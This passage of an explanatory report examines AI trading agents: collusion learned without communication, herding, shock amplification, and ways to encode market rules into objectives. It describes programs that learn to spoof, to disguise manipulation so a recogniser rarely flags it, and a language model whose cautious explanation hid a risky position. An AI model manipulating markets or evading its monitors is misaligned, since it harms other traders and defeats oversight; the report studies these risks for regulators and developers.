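| Copies of itself | About 1 | None | No clear effect |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | None | Gain of 0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.49 | Full match | Loss of 0.18 |

The models trained against tit-for-tat and those trained against the cheater both charged twice their cost and earned nearly the same profit, but only those trained against the cheater would defend that price by matching a cut. Matching cuts was a good way to deal with the cheater, and it also enforced the high price when two copies met, though nobody had rewarded the models for enforcing a cartel. Two firms could create this situation by buying the same model.

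The table shows the first training run, and the result was fragile. Only four of nine runs against the cheater produced enforcement, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No language model learned the more effective response, a costly price war that would have stopped the cheating. The models tried it only 5 to 23 times per run, in about 40,000 opportunities. When Tran and Yu forced the models to choose the price war in one response in ten, they learned it in every run, though mostly only for situations like those in which it had been forced. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs with 30 times as much experience. The weak enforcement may therefore reflect limited exploration more than a limit on what such models could learn with longer training.

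The models' notes and messages are a poor guide to whether they are colluding. Untrained models sometimes mentioned price wars in their notes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. When Tran and Yu let traders based on another model exchange messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, yet no trader responded to a deviation. A compliance team searching the messages for collusion would have flagged these traders, which were not colluding, and missed a tit-for-tat program that sent no messages.

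### Why the cause changes the remedy

A firm whose program has simply learned to place small orders is losing money. In the example, it could earn $141 more per period by placing larger orders, and its rival would not retaliate. The firm's interest therefore matches the public's, at least until the rival makes the same correction and both return to earning $1,000. The firm can fix the training by updating the program with what other orders would have earned, or by making it keep trying large orders for longer. A new competitor could also enter the market and take the profit that the existing programs miss.

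Better training and new competitors do little to break up collusion when trading programs retaliate against rivals that cheat. Trading more aggressively loses money once a rival retaliates, so better training may only make a program better at holding back, and a new competitor faces the same punishment. Breaking up the collusion requires weakening the link between cheating and retaliation, for instance by preventing programs from reacting to rivals' past behaviour, or by publishing trading data later or in less detail. Firms probably wouldn't make these changes voluntarily, because holding back is profitable, so a regulator or an exchange would more likely have to require them.

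A remedy for collusion that works in one market can make it worse in another. When a program is trained to optimize only for the current period, the threat of later punishment no longer affects its choices. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, this brought prices down to the competitive level against a tit-for-tat rival, but in their trading market it moved the agents further from competition, from 0.86 to 1.24.

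Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent before acting against collusion, because people find it hard to coordinate without talking. He thinks this approach may need to change for algorithms. If regulators judged programs by their profits instead, they would also penalise firms whose programs were merely badly trained. A test for retaliation would avoid that, but it needs working copies of both firms' programs, and neither firm has the other's.

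### Whether simulated results carry over to real markets

People may behave differently in a laboratory than in real life, but Goldstein argues that AI agents "do not know the difference between the two", which makes the results of this research "quite credible" for real markets.

That deals with only part of the problem, because an agent that would behave identically in the same situation can still face different situations in a simulation and a real market. Goldstein's results change with the amount of noise and the type of algorithm, and Tran and Yu found punishment in one simulated market but not in another. Their trading model, as they acknowledge, leaves out order books, inventories and multiple assets. The number of traders matters too. With ten programs in the earlier example instead of two, each would earn $225 by holding back and $681 by cheating, and the others would have to compete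 for four periods rather than two to make cheating unprofitable.

Training time is another obstacle to collusion. Tran and Yu's Q-learning agents needed millions of periods. If a period is a trading day, a million periods take about 4,000 years, so a firm would have to train such an agent against simulated rivals. Any collusion it learned would then have to persist against rivals it had not trained with. Even small changes can affect how trained language models behave. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the instructions of 19 trained models, 12 charged that price instead of the one they had learned.

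Trading firms may not be using reinforcement learning yet. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cites a survey of proprietary trading firms by the Dutch regulator AFM. The survey found that machine learning was common, but it mainly meant simple statistical models that forecast from order-book data and recent prices. Most firms thought reinforcement learning was promising for the future. Goldstein notes that researchers can't check his results against market data because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

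The simulations show that agents can collude without communicating, and that some conditions make this more likely, such as low noise and agents running copies of the same model. They can't show how common such collusion is or will be.

### Herding

Herding doesn't require any program to take account of the others. Suppose 20 programs trade the same share, and each one's net order over an hour has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two programs' orders, the standard deviation of their total is:

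10,000 × √(20 × (1 + 19ρ))

With the earlier price impact of 1 cent per 1,000 shares, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of total order | Typical price move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,700 shares | 45 cents |
| 0.1 | 76,200 shares | 76 cents |
| 0.5 | 144,900 shares | $1.45 |
| 1 | 200,000 shares | $2.00 |

Each program's orders have the same average size and variability in every row, so a firm can't tell from its own order sizes which row applies. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the typical price move 70% larger.

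Hall expects AI to raise this correlation in the medium term. Investors move money to whichever approach performs best, so once firms agree on the best design for a trading model, there is little reason to fund another. Human traders can each absorb only some of the available information, and their different blind spots make the market more varied. That variety would be lost if every model could process all the information. As more money follows one strategy, traders have to borrow more to maintain their returns, which makes a surprise more damaging. Hall compares this with the late 1990s, when many firms hired mathematicians to look for the same kinds of price differences. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

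He calls this an intuition and says it could be wrong, since models trained with different data, settings and horizons might be as varied as people. He thinks AI could increase variety at first and reduce it later. Ross, So, De Simone, Pozniak and Lo (2026) report that AI models' behaviour becomes more correlated as the models become more capable, which fits his expectation. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two models that both reach the right answer will agree. Shared mistakes are more dangerous for a market because nobody is left to trade against them.

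Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised concerns in November 2026 about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). In a Federal Reserve experiment, however, language models relied more on their own information than people do and copied other traders less.

Risk limits can cause herding even among programs with different forecasts, a possibility that Hall also mentions. Suppose ten programs each hold 50,000 shares and sell them all if the price drops to a set level. Each sale lowers the price by 50 cents. Bad news then takes the price from $100 to $99:

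| Selling levels | Programs that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| All at $99 | 10 | $94.00 |
| $99, $98.60, $98.20 and so on | 10 | $94.00 |
| $99, $98, $97 and so on | 1 | $98.50 |

Different limits help only if the gaps between them are larger than the price impact of one sale. Each firm would consider its own limit a sensible way to cap its losses, and it can't see where the others have set theirs.

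### Learning to make a shock worse

The programs in that example amplify a shock by accident. Hall also argues that a program could learn to amplify shocks because doing so is profitable. Some traders make money by predicting what others will have to buy or sell. A program rewarded for profit might learn that its best opportunities come when markets are unstable, and then act to make instability more likely or more extreme.

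Suppose a fund will sell 200,000 shares if the price falls to $99, and a program has learned to expect this. The program may hold a position of no more than 50,000 shares in either direction. The price is $100.50 until bad news lowers it to $99.30. With the same price impact as before:

1. The program borrows 40,000 shares and sells them, which lowers the price to $98.90. It receives $99.10 a share on average.
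2. The fund's limit is triggered. It sells 200,000 shares, and the price falls to $96.90.
3. The program buys back 40,000 shares, which raises the price to $97.30. It pays $97.10 on average and returns them to the lender.

The program earns $2 a share, or $80,000 before costs. The news lowered the price by $1.20, and the program's trades deepened the fall to $3.60 at its worst. Without the fund, the same trades would have earned nothing, because the price impact here is linear. In a real market, other traders might buy from the fund and limit the fall, but in a crisis they may withdraw.

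Hall presented this as a thought experiment about future systems and said he wasn't seeing it in markets. Programs in the manipulation experiments did learn to exploit traders who followed predictable rules, which offers some indirect support, but the experiments didn't test the response to an outside shock. Human traders already have the same incentive, which market abuse rules are meant to restrain.

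In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning is about what could happen, so it doesn't conflict with what he told the committee.

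Hall's most practical point is that the incentive may stay hidden on normal days. When the price is $100.50, the program in the example can push it down by at most 50 cents before reaching its position limit, and the fund doesn't sell until the price falls to $99. Selling would gain the program nothing, so its records would look harmless while the market stayed calm. Its developers would see the behaviour only if they tested it at a price like $99.30, with a simulated fund that was about to sell.

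## Writing market rules and side-effect limits into the objective

A profit formula leaves out the law, and it leaves out lawful side effects such as a lower price for everyone else who is selling. Developers have four main ways to add them:

| Method | What the developers supply | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | A list of actions | Conduct the program never needs |
| Penalty in the reward | A charge for each violation | Harm that the firm can price |
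| Constraint with a budget | A permitted average amount | Side effects that are acceptable up to a level |
| Learned recogniser | Labelled examples of bad conduct | Conduct that nobody can define precisely |

A recogniser only detects conduct, so developers must combine it with one of the other methods or use its output to change the reward. All four methods are easier to apply to side effects, which a firm can measure in cents or shares, than to market rules.

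### Why the rules are hard to code

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC interpreted this to require more than recklessness. Traders who cancel in good faith, for instance after part of an order has traded, are not spoofing. But a partial trade doesn't by itself rule out spoofing, and a single order can break the law if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before it traded. To decide whether a trader was spoofing, the CFTC considers market conditions, the trader's pattern of activity and any other relevant circumstances.

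An order log records cancellations but not the reasons for them, and honest market makers cancel all the time. The market maker in the earlier example replaces two orders whenever it buys a share, because it lowers both of its quotes by 20 cents. One legal commentary, *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)*, called the definition overbroad because traders probably cancel most of their orders. But expecting to cancel an order is different from wanting to cancel it. A market maker expects to cancel most quotes but is happy when one trades, whereas a spoofer usually loses money if the fake order trades. A program's developers can't tell which is which from any single order.

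The order of a trader's actions can help distinguish spoofing from harmless trading. In an example from Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof*, a trader who buys, places three bids just below the best price, sells, and then cancels all three bids appears to be spoofing. Another trader takes the same eight actions in a different order, placing a bid and cancelling it, selling, placing two more bids, buying, and cancelling both. That looks harmless. A rule that checks one action at a time would treat the two traders the same.

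The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) also defines manipulation partly by its effects. Manipulation includes any order that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The regulation explicitly covers algorithmic orders and cancellations. Developers can measure effects more easily than intent, but whether a signal is misleading depends on how other traders would interpret it. An annex lists warning signs, but these don't necessarily amount to manipulation on their own, and the list is incomplete. Coding each sign as a ban would therefore block some lawful trading and still miss some manipulation.

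A few rules do translate well. The same regulation defines manipulation to include taking a position in a share, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The agent that learned to write social-media posts in Byrd's later experiment could easily have broken this rule. A firm could stop its program from posting about anything it holds, or add a disclosure to every post.

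The legal standard can also change during the day. The CFTC needs to show only recklessness for trading that disrupts the closing period, when exchanges set official prices. CME Group objected that it was impractical to assess market conditions before every order when programs trade in milliseconds, but the CFTC still recommended that traders do so. A developer could respond by setting tighter limits near the close.

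### Who answers when nobody intended the trade

If a learning program discovers spoofing by itself, there may be no human intent to prove. Byrd thought this might not count as a violation under the US guidance. The legal scholar Alessio Azzutti sees a similar problem in Europe. Azzutti writes in *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* that the EU defines manipulation mostly by its effects, but prosecutors must still prove intent or another mental state, such as negligence, to treat it as a crime.

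Deterrence weakens if a lack of human intent makes conviction less likely. In the standard economic model, people break the law if the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction. Suppose manipulation earns $2,000 and the fine is $20,000. The fine deters manipulation if the chance of conviction is more than 10%. If the lack of human intent reduces that chance from 15% to 5%, the expected fine falls from $3,000 to $1,000, and manipulation becomes profitable at other traders' expense.

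*Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) proposes replacing the test of intent with one based on harm to the market, and introducing several layers of criminal and administrative liability. It also suggests considering whether to pay private "bounty hunters" to help enforce the rules. The argument builds on *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021). A harm-based test would give firms a stronger reason to take care when they develop a program, but it would need to excuse honest trades that move the price, such as a pension fund's large sale.

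Regulators tend to think responsibility is already clear. Hall said the trading manager is responsible for harmful behaviour by an algorithm. A manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one can't use its complexity as an excuse, even if the model behaved differently from the simplified explanation they were given. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) takes the same view of firms that use self-learning models. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considers an investment firm "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the algorithmic trading requirements, even if it uses somebody else's algorithm. ESMA stated this in a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors, which it describes as non-binding.

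These views conflict less than they seem to, because the regulators explain who has to control the program, while Azzutti asks what a prosecutor could prove after it has manipulated the market. A firm might avoid a conviction for manipulation and still be punished for failing to test its program, so anyone writing an objective should assume that the firm will have to answer for the result. If the firm keeps the program running after its own checks have flagged a pattern, it will also have a much harder time arguing that nobody intended what followed.

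Fines can change how managers behave, but they often come years after the trade and are not part of the program's training. Developers therefore have to change the program's actions or its reward.

### Forbidding actions

Byrd tested the simplest method in a simulated stock market. The market had 500 traders who placed random orders around their own estimate of the share's value, 500 who traded when the price differed from their estimate, and ten fast traders who predicted price changes from the order book. Spoofing works mainly on the fast traders, because they treat waiting orders as a sign of demand.

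A Q-learning program then learned to trade in this market. Its reward was the profit or loss each time it closed a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. One version could only buy immediately, sell what it held, or do nothing. It couldn't spoof, because it had no way to place an order and then cancel it. This version earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on only 5% of days.

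A ban like this is easy to check, but how much it interferes with a program's work depends on what the program is for. An execution algorithm that sells shares for a pension fund doesn't need to place buy orders, so forbidding them barely limits it and rules out the spoofing in FMSB's example, where the program places large orders on the opposite side of the book. A market maker, though, has to place orders on both sides and cancel them often. If it isn't allowed to cancel, it has to keep buying at its old price after bad news.

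The firm could instead make every order stay in the book for at least half a second. Coscia's program, described earlier, cancelled its large orders sooner than that, so the rule would have exposed them to trades for longer. It would also expose honest quotes for longer, so the market maker would have to widen its spread to cover the extra losses.

The ban should apply during training as well as in live trading. Otherwise the program may learn a plan that depends on the forbidden action, such as buying shares because it expects to push up the price with fake bids. If the firm blocks the fake bids only in live trading, the program still buys the shares. A ban on particular actions also can't prevent manipulation that consists entirely of ordinary trades, like the $57 round trip in the earlier example.

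### Learning not to spoof

Byrd trained a recogniser on examples of conduct that is hard to define. Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed on purpose. It bought shares, placed bids just below the best price, and waited for other traders to push the price up. While it waited, it kept moving its bids so that they stayed close to the market without trading. It then sold its shares and cancelled the bids.

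Byrd recorded every trader's orders and cancellations and divided them into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3% of which came from the spoofer. A neural network learned to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the rest using only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side. Its output is a number from 0 to 1, written Θ (theta), where 1 means that the sequence looks like spoofing. In a test on new sequences, it wrongly flagged 36 of roughly 505,000 honest sequences and missed one of about 17,000 from the spoofer.

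Spoofers would almost certainly be harder to identify in a real market. In the simulation, knowing whether an action was an order or a cancellation was nearly enough alone to identify the spoofer, which suggests that the other simulated traders cancelled in very different patterns. Market makers who constantly replace their quotes would look more like the spoofer.

Next, Byrd gave the learning program from the previous experiment three more actions: placing a bid slightly below the market, cancelling its orders, and refreshing a bid after the price had moved. The reward was still only profit. The program learned to spoof, and the recogniser's average output was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a hand-written spoofing policy using the same actions and 0 for an honest one. It earned between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its bids. Because each action was ordinary,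 this is better evidence that a program can discover manipulation than an experiment that includes a "manipulate" action. But the program had only six actions, which Byrd had already shown were enough to spoof profitably. A program with thousands of possible orders would have more to search through.

Byrd then tried two ways to steer it away from spoofing. The first changed the reward for closing a profitable position:

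New reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

With Θ at 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as $100. The second method changed how the program chose its actions and left the reward unchanged. Before each choice, the recogniser evaluated the sequence that each possible action would create. The program then multiplied each action's estimated value by 1 − Θ, which usually made suspicious actions less likely.

| Program | Average Θ | Profit per day | Average result of order-book traders |
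|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, changed reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, changed choice | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The second row is for bids of 2,500 shares. The guided programs made about two-thirds less profit than the unguided program did with bids of that size, a difference of roughly $40,000 a day. They made more than 80% less than it did with its most profitable bid size. They also avoided its rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thought happened when its fake bids accidentally traded.

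Byrd concluded that the guided programs stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. The guided programs earned about 50 times as much as the program that couldn't spoof, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much as they did against it. Some of this may be honest profit, since placing bids below the market is a legitimate way to buy more cheaply. But the results would look similar if the programs had learned to spoof less often, or in ways that the recogniser missed. Byrd defined spoofing for this study as a high value of Θ, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Hiding the guided program's unfilled bids from the order-book traders could separate them, because this should eliminate profits from spoofing but leave most of the honest profits.

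The formulas have weaknesses too. Multiplying a profit by 1 − Θ can shrink it but never turn it into a loss. The hand-written spoofing policy earned about $48,600 a day, and reducing that by 84% leaves around $7,700, while the honest policy earned $517. A program could therefore still choose obvious spoofing over honest trading, and would do better still by making its spoofing slightly less obvious. The method that changes the choice has a different problem with actions that are likely to lose money. If the expected loss is $200 and Θ is 0.9, the formula reduces it to $20, which makes the suspicious action more attractive.

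### How large a penalty has to be

Subtracting a fixed amount for each flag avoids both problems, because a large enough penalty makes manipulation a loss. Suppose that manipulation adds $2,000 to the profit of each episode, meaning one complete run of trading. The recogniser flags 80% of manipulative episodes and 5% of honest ones. With a penalty of P dollars per flag, the average effects on the score are:

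Manipulative episode: 2,000 − 0.80 × P

Honest episode: −0.05 × P

Honest trading scores higher if 0.75 × P is more than 2,000, so the penalty must exceed about $2,667. At that penalty, false alarms lower the score of honest trading by about $133 an episode. No money leaves the firm, but the penalty discourages honest trades that resemble manipulation. If honest trading earns less than $133 an episode, the program will score best by not trading at all.

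In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the difference between the two flag rates. A better recogniser therefore makes the penalty much cheaper for honest trading:

| Manipulative episodes flagged | Honest episodes flagged | Minimum penalty | Average cost to honest trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | $2,128 | $21 |
| 80% | 5% | $2,667 | $133 |
| 80% | 20% | $3,333 | $667 |
| 50% | 5% | $4,444 | $222 |

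The penalty should be based on the largest gain the program could make from manipulation, including gains on contracts elsewhere, as in the benchmark-manipulation experiment. Suppose manipulation earns $500 on quiet days and $3,500 on busy ones, with the same average of $2,000. A penalty of $2,700 stops the program from manipulating on quiet days, but the program still comes out $1,475 ahead when it manipulates on busy ones. Preventing that takes a penalty of about $4,667, which costs honest trading $233 an episode.

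### Avoiding the recogniser instead of the conduct

The program doesn't have to stop manipulating to avoid the penalty. It can also look for a version that the recogniser rarely flags. Suppose it finds one that earns slightly less, and the penalty is $3,000:

| Conduct | Extra profit | Flagged | Average penalty | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trading | $0 | 5% | $150 | −$150 |
| Original manipulation | $2,000 | 80% | $2,400 | −$400 |
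| Disguised manipulation | $1,500 | 10% | $300 | +$1,200 |

The disguised version now scores best. Making it unprofitable would take a penalty of more than $30,000, which would cost honest trading over $1,500 an episode. If the recogniser flagged the disguised version no more often than honest trading, no penalty would make it score below honest trading.

A trading system can learn to evade a penalty without any plan to deceive, because training favours any variation that escapes the penalty. Byrd describes an earlier experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by making its orders look like market making, while a detector learned to catch it.

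It is a warning sign if the recogniser flags the program less often while profits and other traders' losses stay high. The firm can retrain the recogniser on the new behaviour, but the program may then find another way to evade it. The firm should probably also keep a second recogniser, built from different examples, that never affects the reward. If the program has really stopped manipulating the market, both recognisers should flag it less often. If only the one used in training does, the program has probably learned to evade that recogniser.

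More training can also undo a penalty's effect. AFM warns that harmful behaviour may survive integrity constraints in the objective, and that later training can weaken those constraints. It wants firms to be able to show that the constraints still work after retraining, and to record each version of the model and every change to its objective. Byrd's changed reward affects what the program learns, so some of its effect might last even if the firm removed the recogniser after training. Byrd's other method, which changes the program's choice, works only while the recogniser is running. Without the recogniser, the program would be free to choose the actions it had learned were most profitable.

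### Constraints with a budget

Instead of choosing a penalty, the firm can set the amount of a side effect or the number of flags it will tolerate, and let the training find the penalty. The problem is then to

maximise average profit, subject to average flags per episode ≤ b

where b is the budget. The usual way to solve it is to combine the two parts with a multiplier, μ (mu), which can't be negative:

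L = average profit − μ × (average flags − b)

The program is trained to make L as large as possible. To the program, μ is simply a penalty per flag. After each round of training, the system compares the flags with the budget and adjusts the multiplier:

New μ = old μ + step × (average flags − b), or zero if that is negative

In the manipulation from the penalty example, let the budget be 5% and the step $1,000. μ starts at zero, so the program always manipulates and the recogniser flags 80% of episodes. That is 75 percentage points over budget, so μ rises by $750 per round and reaches $3,000 after four rounds. Honest trading scores higher once μ is above $2,667, so the program switches to it, flags fall to 5%, and μ stops changing.

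With a slightly looser budget of 8%, honest trading is 3 points under budget, so μ falls by $30 a round until manipulation pays again. The program then manipulates for a round, μ jumps by $720, and the cycle repeats about every 25 rounds. The program meets its budget on average, but a firm that stopped training in the wrong round would release a version that manipulates in every episode.

A budget below 5% would punish honest trading, because false alarms alone would put an honest program over it. The firm would have to know the false-alarm rate quite precisely, and that rate may change with the market. The CFTC says that a single instance of spoofing can break the law, so staying within the budget wouldn't make a program that spoofs in 4% of episodes compliant.

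Budgets make more sense for side effects that are lawful in moderation. Take the sale of 100,000 shares from the section on execution, with a risk aversion of 0.00001 per dollar. The best schedule sells 46,596 shares in the first period, lowering the price by about 4.7 cents. Suppose the firm wants to limit the fall to 3 cents in any period, or 30,000 shares:

| Schedule | Largest price fall | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
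|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.7 cents | $3,107 | $12,462 |
| At most 3 cents a period | 3 cents | $2,402 | $16,706 |

The limit lowers the average cost of selling by about $700 but adds risk. At this level of risk aversion, the added risk outweighs the saving, leaving the firm worse off by the equivalent of about $530. The limit applies to every period, so it is stricter than a budget for the average. It is also easier to enforce, because the firm knows how many shares it is selling and doesn't need a recogniser.

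### Training on the rule book

A firm could also try to teach a system the rules themselves. Hall pointed to a 2022 paper in which the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". The model evaluated its own answers against the document, and was trained to give answers that fitted it better. Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require trading systems to include their rule books in such a constitution. He wasn't sure this was necessary, since managers are already responsible for compliance and should be using the rules in training.

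He also doubted that one version would suit every firm. Each would have to adapt the rules to its own models, update the training whenever it found a model behaving differently from what the regulator intended, and keep repeating the rules so that later training didn't erase them. The firm would also have to test whether the system valued compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught".

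This approach might handle vague rules better than a formula does. A language model can assess whether an unusual pattern of orders has an innocent explanation, which is closer to how the CFTC decides. But a program that sends orders in microseconds can't interpret written rules, so a language model would have to judge its behaviour during training, and that judgement would become the reward. The language model would then be another recogniser, and the program could learn to score well without following the rules. It would also be harder to inspect than a fixed penalty. Hall made a similar point about training on human ratings, which saves the firm from writing a reward function but leaves it with one that nobody knows.

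### Adding public-policy aims

The rules prohibit certain conduct, but they don't require a firm to make the market more stable. Breeden raised the possibility of going further, though she did not propose a formula. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate markets of AI agents and find out which features of their design cause herding. She said this work could explore "whether agents' objective functions could incorporate public policy objectives", along with market-wide limits on faulty models.

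The objective could subtract a penalty whenever the program sells into a falling market, but the penalty is hard to set because such sales can be justified. The seller may urgently need cash, or the price may need to fall because of bad news, in which case penalizing every sale would slow the adjustment. To penalize only harmful sales, someone would have to know the right price, or at least separate the program's effect on the price from that of other traders.

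The larger objection is that the firm pays while others get most of the benefit. In the example above, limiting the price fall to 3 cents costs the fund the equivalent of $530, while other sellers get better prices. A broker that used the limit voluntarily might lose clients to one that didn't. Hall described the same conflict more generally, between traders who want to maximise their returns and a public that needs a stable and efficient market. Some firms may accept a small cost to protect their reputation, but they would probably accept a large cost only under a rule that applied to their competitors too.

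Such a rule could create a new problem by making systems act alike. The price limit suggested earlier for the 2010 order stops the program from selling while the price is more than 2% below its starting level. This works well for one seller. But suppose ten programs use it with the same starting price of $100, and every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 1 cent. When the price recovers to $98.10, all ten start selling again. If each sells 5,000 shares, the price drops by 50 cents to $97.60 and they all stop. They might repeat this several times, delaying the recovery the limit was meant to protect. A program that learned where the others would stop could also rush to sell just before the price reached that level.

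Sharing a recogniser carries a similar risk. Byrd suggested that regulators could recommend or require firms to use a group of recognisers covering different kinds of misconduct. If five market makers each used their own, and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, all five would be flagged together only about 3 times in 10 million. If they used the same recogniser and traded in the same way, they would all be flagged together 5% of the time, and a rule to withdraw after a flag would remove all their quotes at once. Real false alarms wouldn't be fully independent, since unusual markets would confuse many recognisers, but sharing a recogniser would make the problem worse. Every trading program could also find the same gap in the shared recogniser.

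Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying the result they want and letting each firm write its own clause. This fits Hall's view that firms should adapt the rules to their own models, but supervisors would then have to check many objectives instead of one.

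## Giving trading goals in words to language-model agents

Language-model agents receive their objective as text. According to the newsletter *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, brokers such as Robinhood now let customers trade through AI agents, so people who have never written code can set a trading objective.

A formula such as the Sharpe ratio gives the same score whenever it is applied to the same returns. A model has to interpret an instruction such as "trade carefully" before results can be scored against it, and different models may interpret it differently. But instructions can cover things that are hard to put into a formula, such as "don't mislead other traders", and a model may fill in some of what an experienced human trader would assume.

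A reward function shapes a program during training, whereas a trader usually gives an instruction to a model that is already trained. The trader can change the objective by editing a sentence, which is convenient but makes it easy to skip testing the new version. The model also has habits from its training that the trader didn't choose.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trial in which six models traded cryptocurrencies with the same instructions. Qwen 3 consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Small changes in wording also affected the models' behavior. When an early prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, the models behaved inconsistently until Nof1 clarified the terms.

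### From the instruction to the order

Language models are slow, so they usually choose a strategy or its settings every few seconds or minutes, while faster code does the trading. Nof1 called each model every two to three minutes. The model returned a coin, a direction, a quantity, the amount of borrowing and an exit plan, and code sent the orders. On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, it reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time. The code then sold automatically when the price reached the model's target of $111,000.

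The model can depart from the firm's goal when it turns words into numbers. In its reasoning before this purchase, Claude stressed discipline and strict risk limits. But the position was worth about $67,000 in an account of $10,259, and by Claude's own estimate it put $997 at risk, nearly a tenth of the account. A supervisor who read only the explanation would have thought the trade much safer than it was.

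The same problem arises when a model chooses settings for another program. Suppose a trader asks a model to make a market maker "a bit more cautious", and the model has to choose the risk aversion γ. In the simulations described earlier, a γ of 0.1 reduced profit by 5% and a γ of 1 reduced it by 29%. Either value could be a reasonable reading of the request.

The reason for a trade can also get lost when a model passes an order to an execution algorithm. Suppose a model reads bad news about a company and tells the algorithm to sell 100,000 shares by the close. A minute later, the company shows that the report was false. The algorithm received only a quantity and a deadline, so it keeps selling until the model sends a new message. Claude's exit plan had a similar gap. It included a condition for abandoning the trade, based on a measure of price momentum, but the model checked this condition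 itself at each review. If the condition was met just after a review, the position would probably stay open for another two minutes or more.

One remedy is to make each instruction to the fast code expire after, say, three minutes unless the language model renews it. But a fault in the model would then stop a sale the fund still wanted.

### Agents that keep following instructions at a loss

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market for agents based on GPT-4o. In the standard version, eight agents each started with 10,000 shares and $1 million in cash. Each share paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 1.40 / 0.05, or $28. A short description gave each agent its role, such as a market maker or a value investor who buys underpriced assets.

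One agent's whole description was "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." When the share price was $29, the agent calculated that a share was worth $28 and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. The description didn't specify a quantity or a price, so the model had to choose them.

Lopez-Lira found that the agents kept to their roles even when doing so lost money, and concluded that language models aim to follow instructions accurately rather than to maximise profit. The main results cover prices and decisions, so they don't show how large such losses might be.

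An agent following an instruction may continue a bad strategy long after a person would have questioned it. This is almost the opposite of reward hacking, in which a program trained on profit may abandon the strategy its firm wanted as soon as another one pays better. Suppose a firm tells an agent to buy $10,000 of a share each time the price falls by 5%. If the price slides from $100 to $60, the agent follows the instruction exactly, buys nine times, and is down about $19,600 on the $90,000 it spent.

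Instructions can also shape the whole market. When Lopez-Lira started the price at $14, it rose towards $28, but from a starting price of $56, it stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents were better at correcting prices that were too low. The roles could also explain this, because two of the eight agents were instructed to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic. Another possible explanation is the market's ban on short selling, which is selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall.

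### What "maximise profit" changed in a herding experiment

The Federal Reserve experiment mentioned earlier tested several ways of wording the goal. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 laboratory trading study by the economists Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

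The traders buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each has a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the colour, each trader decides what to do for each one. A computer then picks one trader, carries out that trader's decision and adjusts the price, and everyone sees the trade. This continues for eight rounds. A trader herds by ignoring the signal and doing what most earlier traders did.

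In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the signal is always best. In the second, the market maker thinks there is probably no news and adjusts the price too slowly. Earlier trades then contain information that the price doesn't, and herding can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a later presentation of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, added the herding rates for the professionals:

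| Behaviour | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals, full price adjustment | 46% | 61% |
| Herded, full price adjustment | 4.9% | 0% |
| Followed both signals, slow price adjustment | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, slow price adjustment | 6.2% | 0% |

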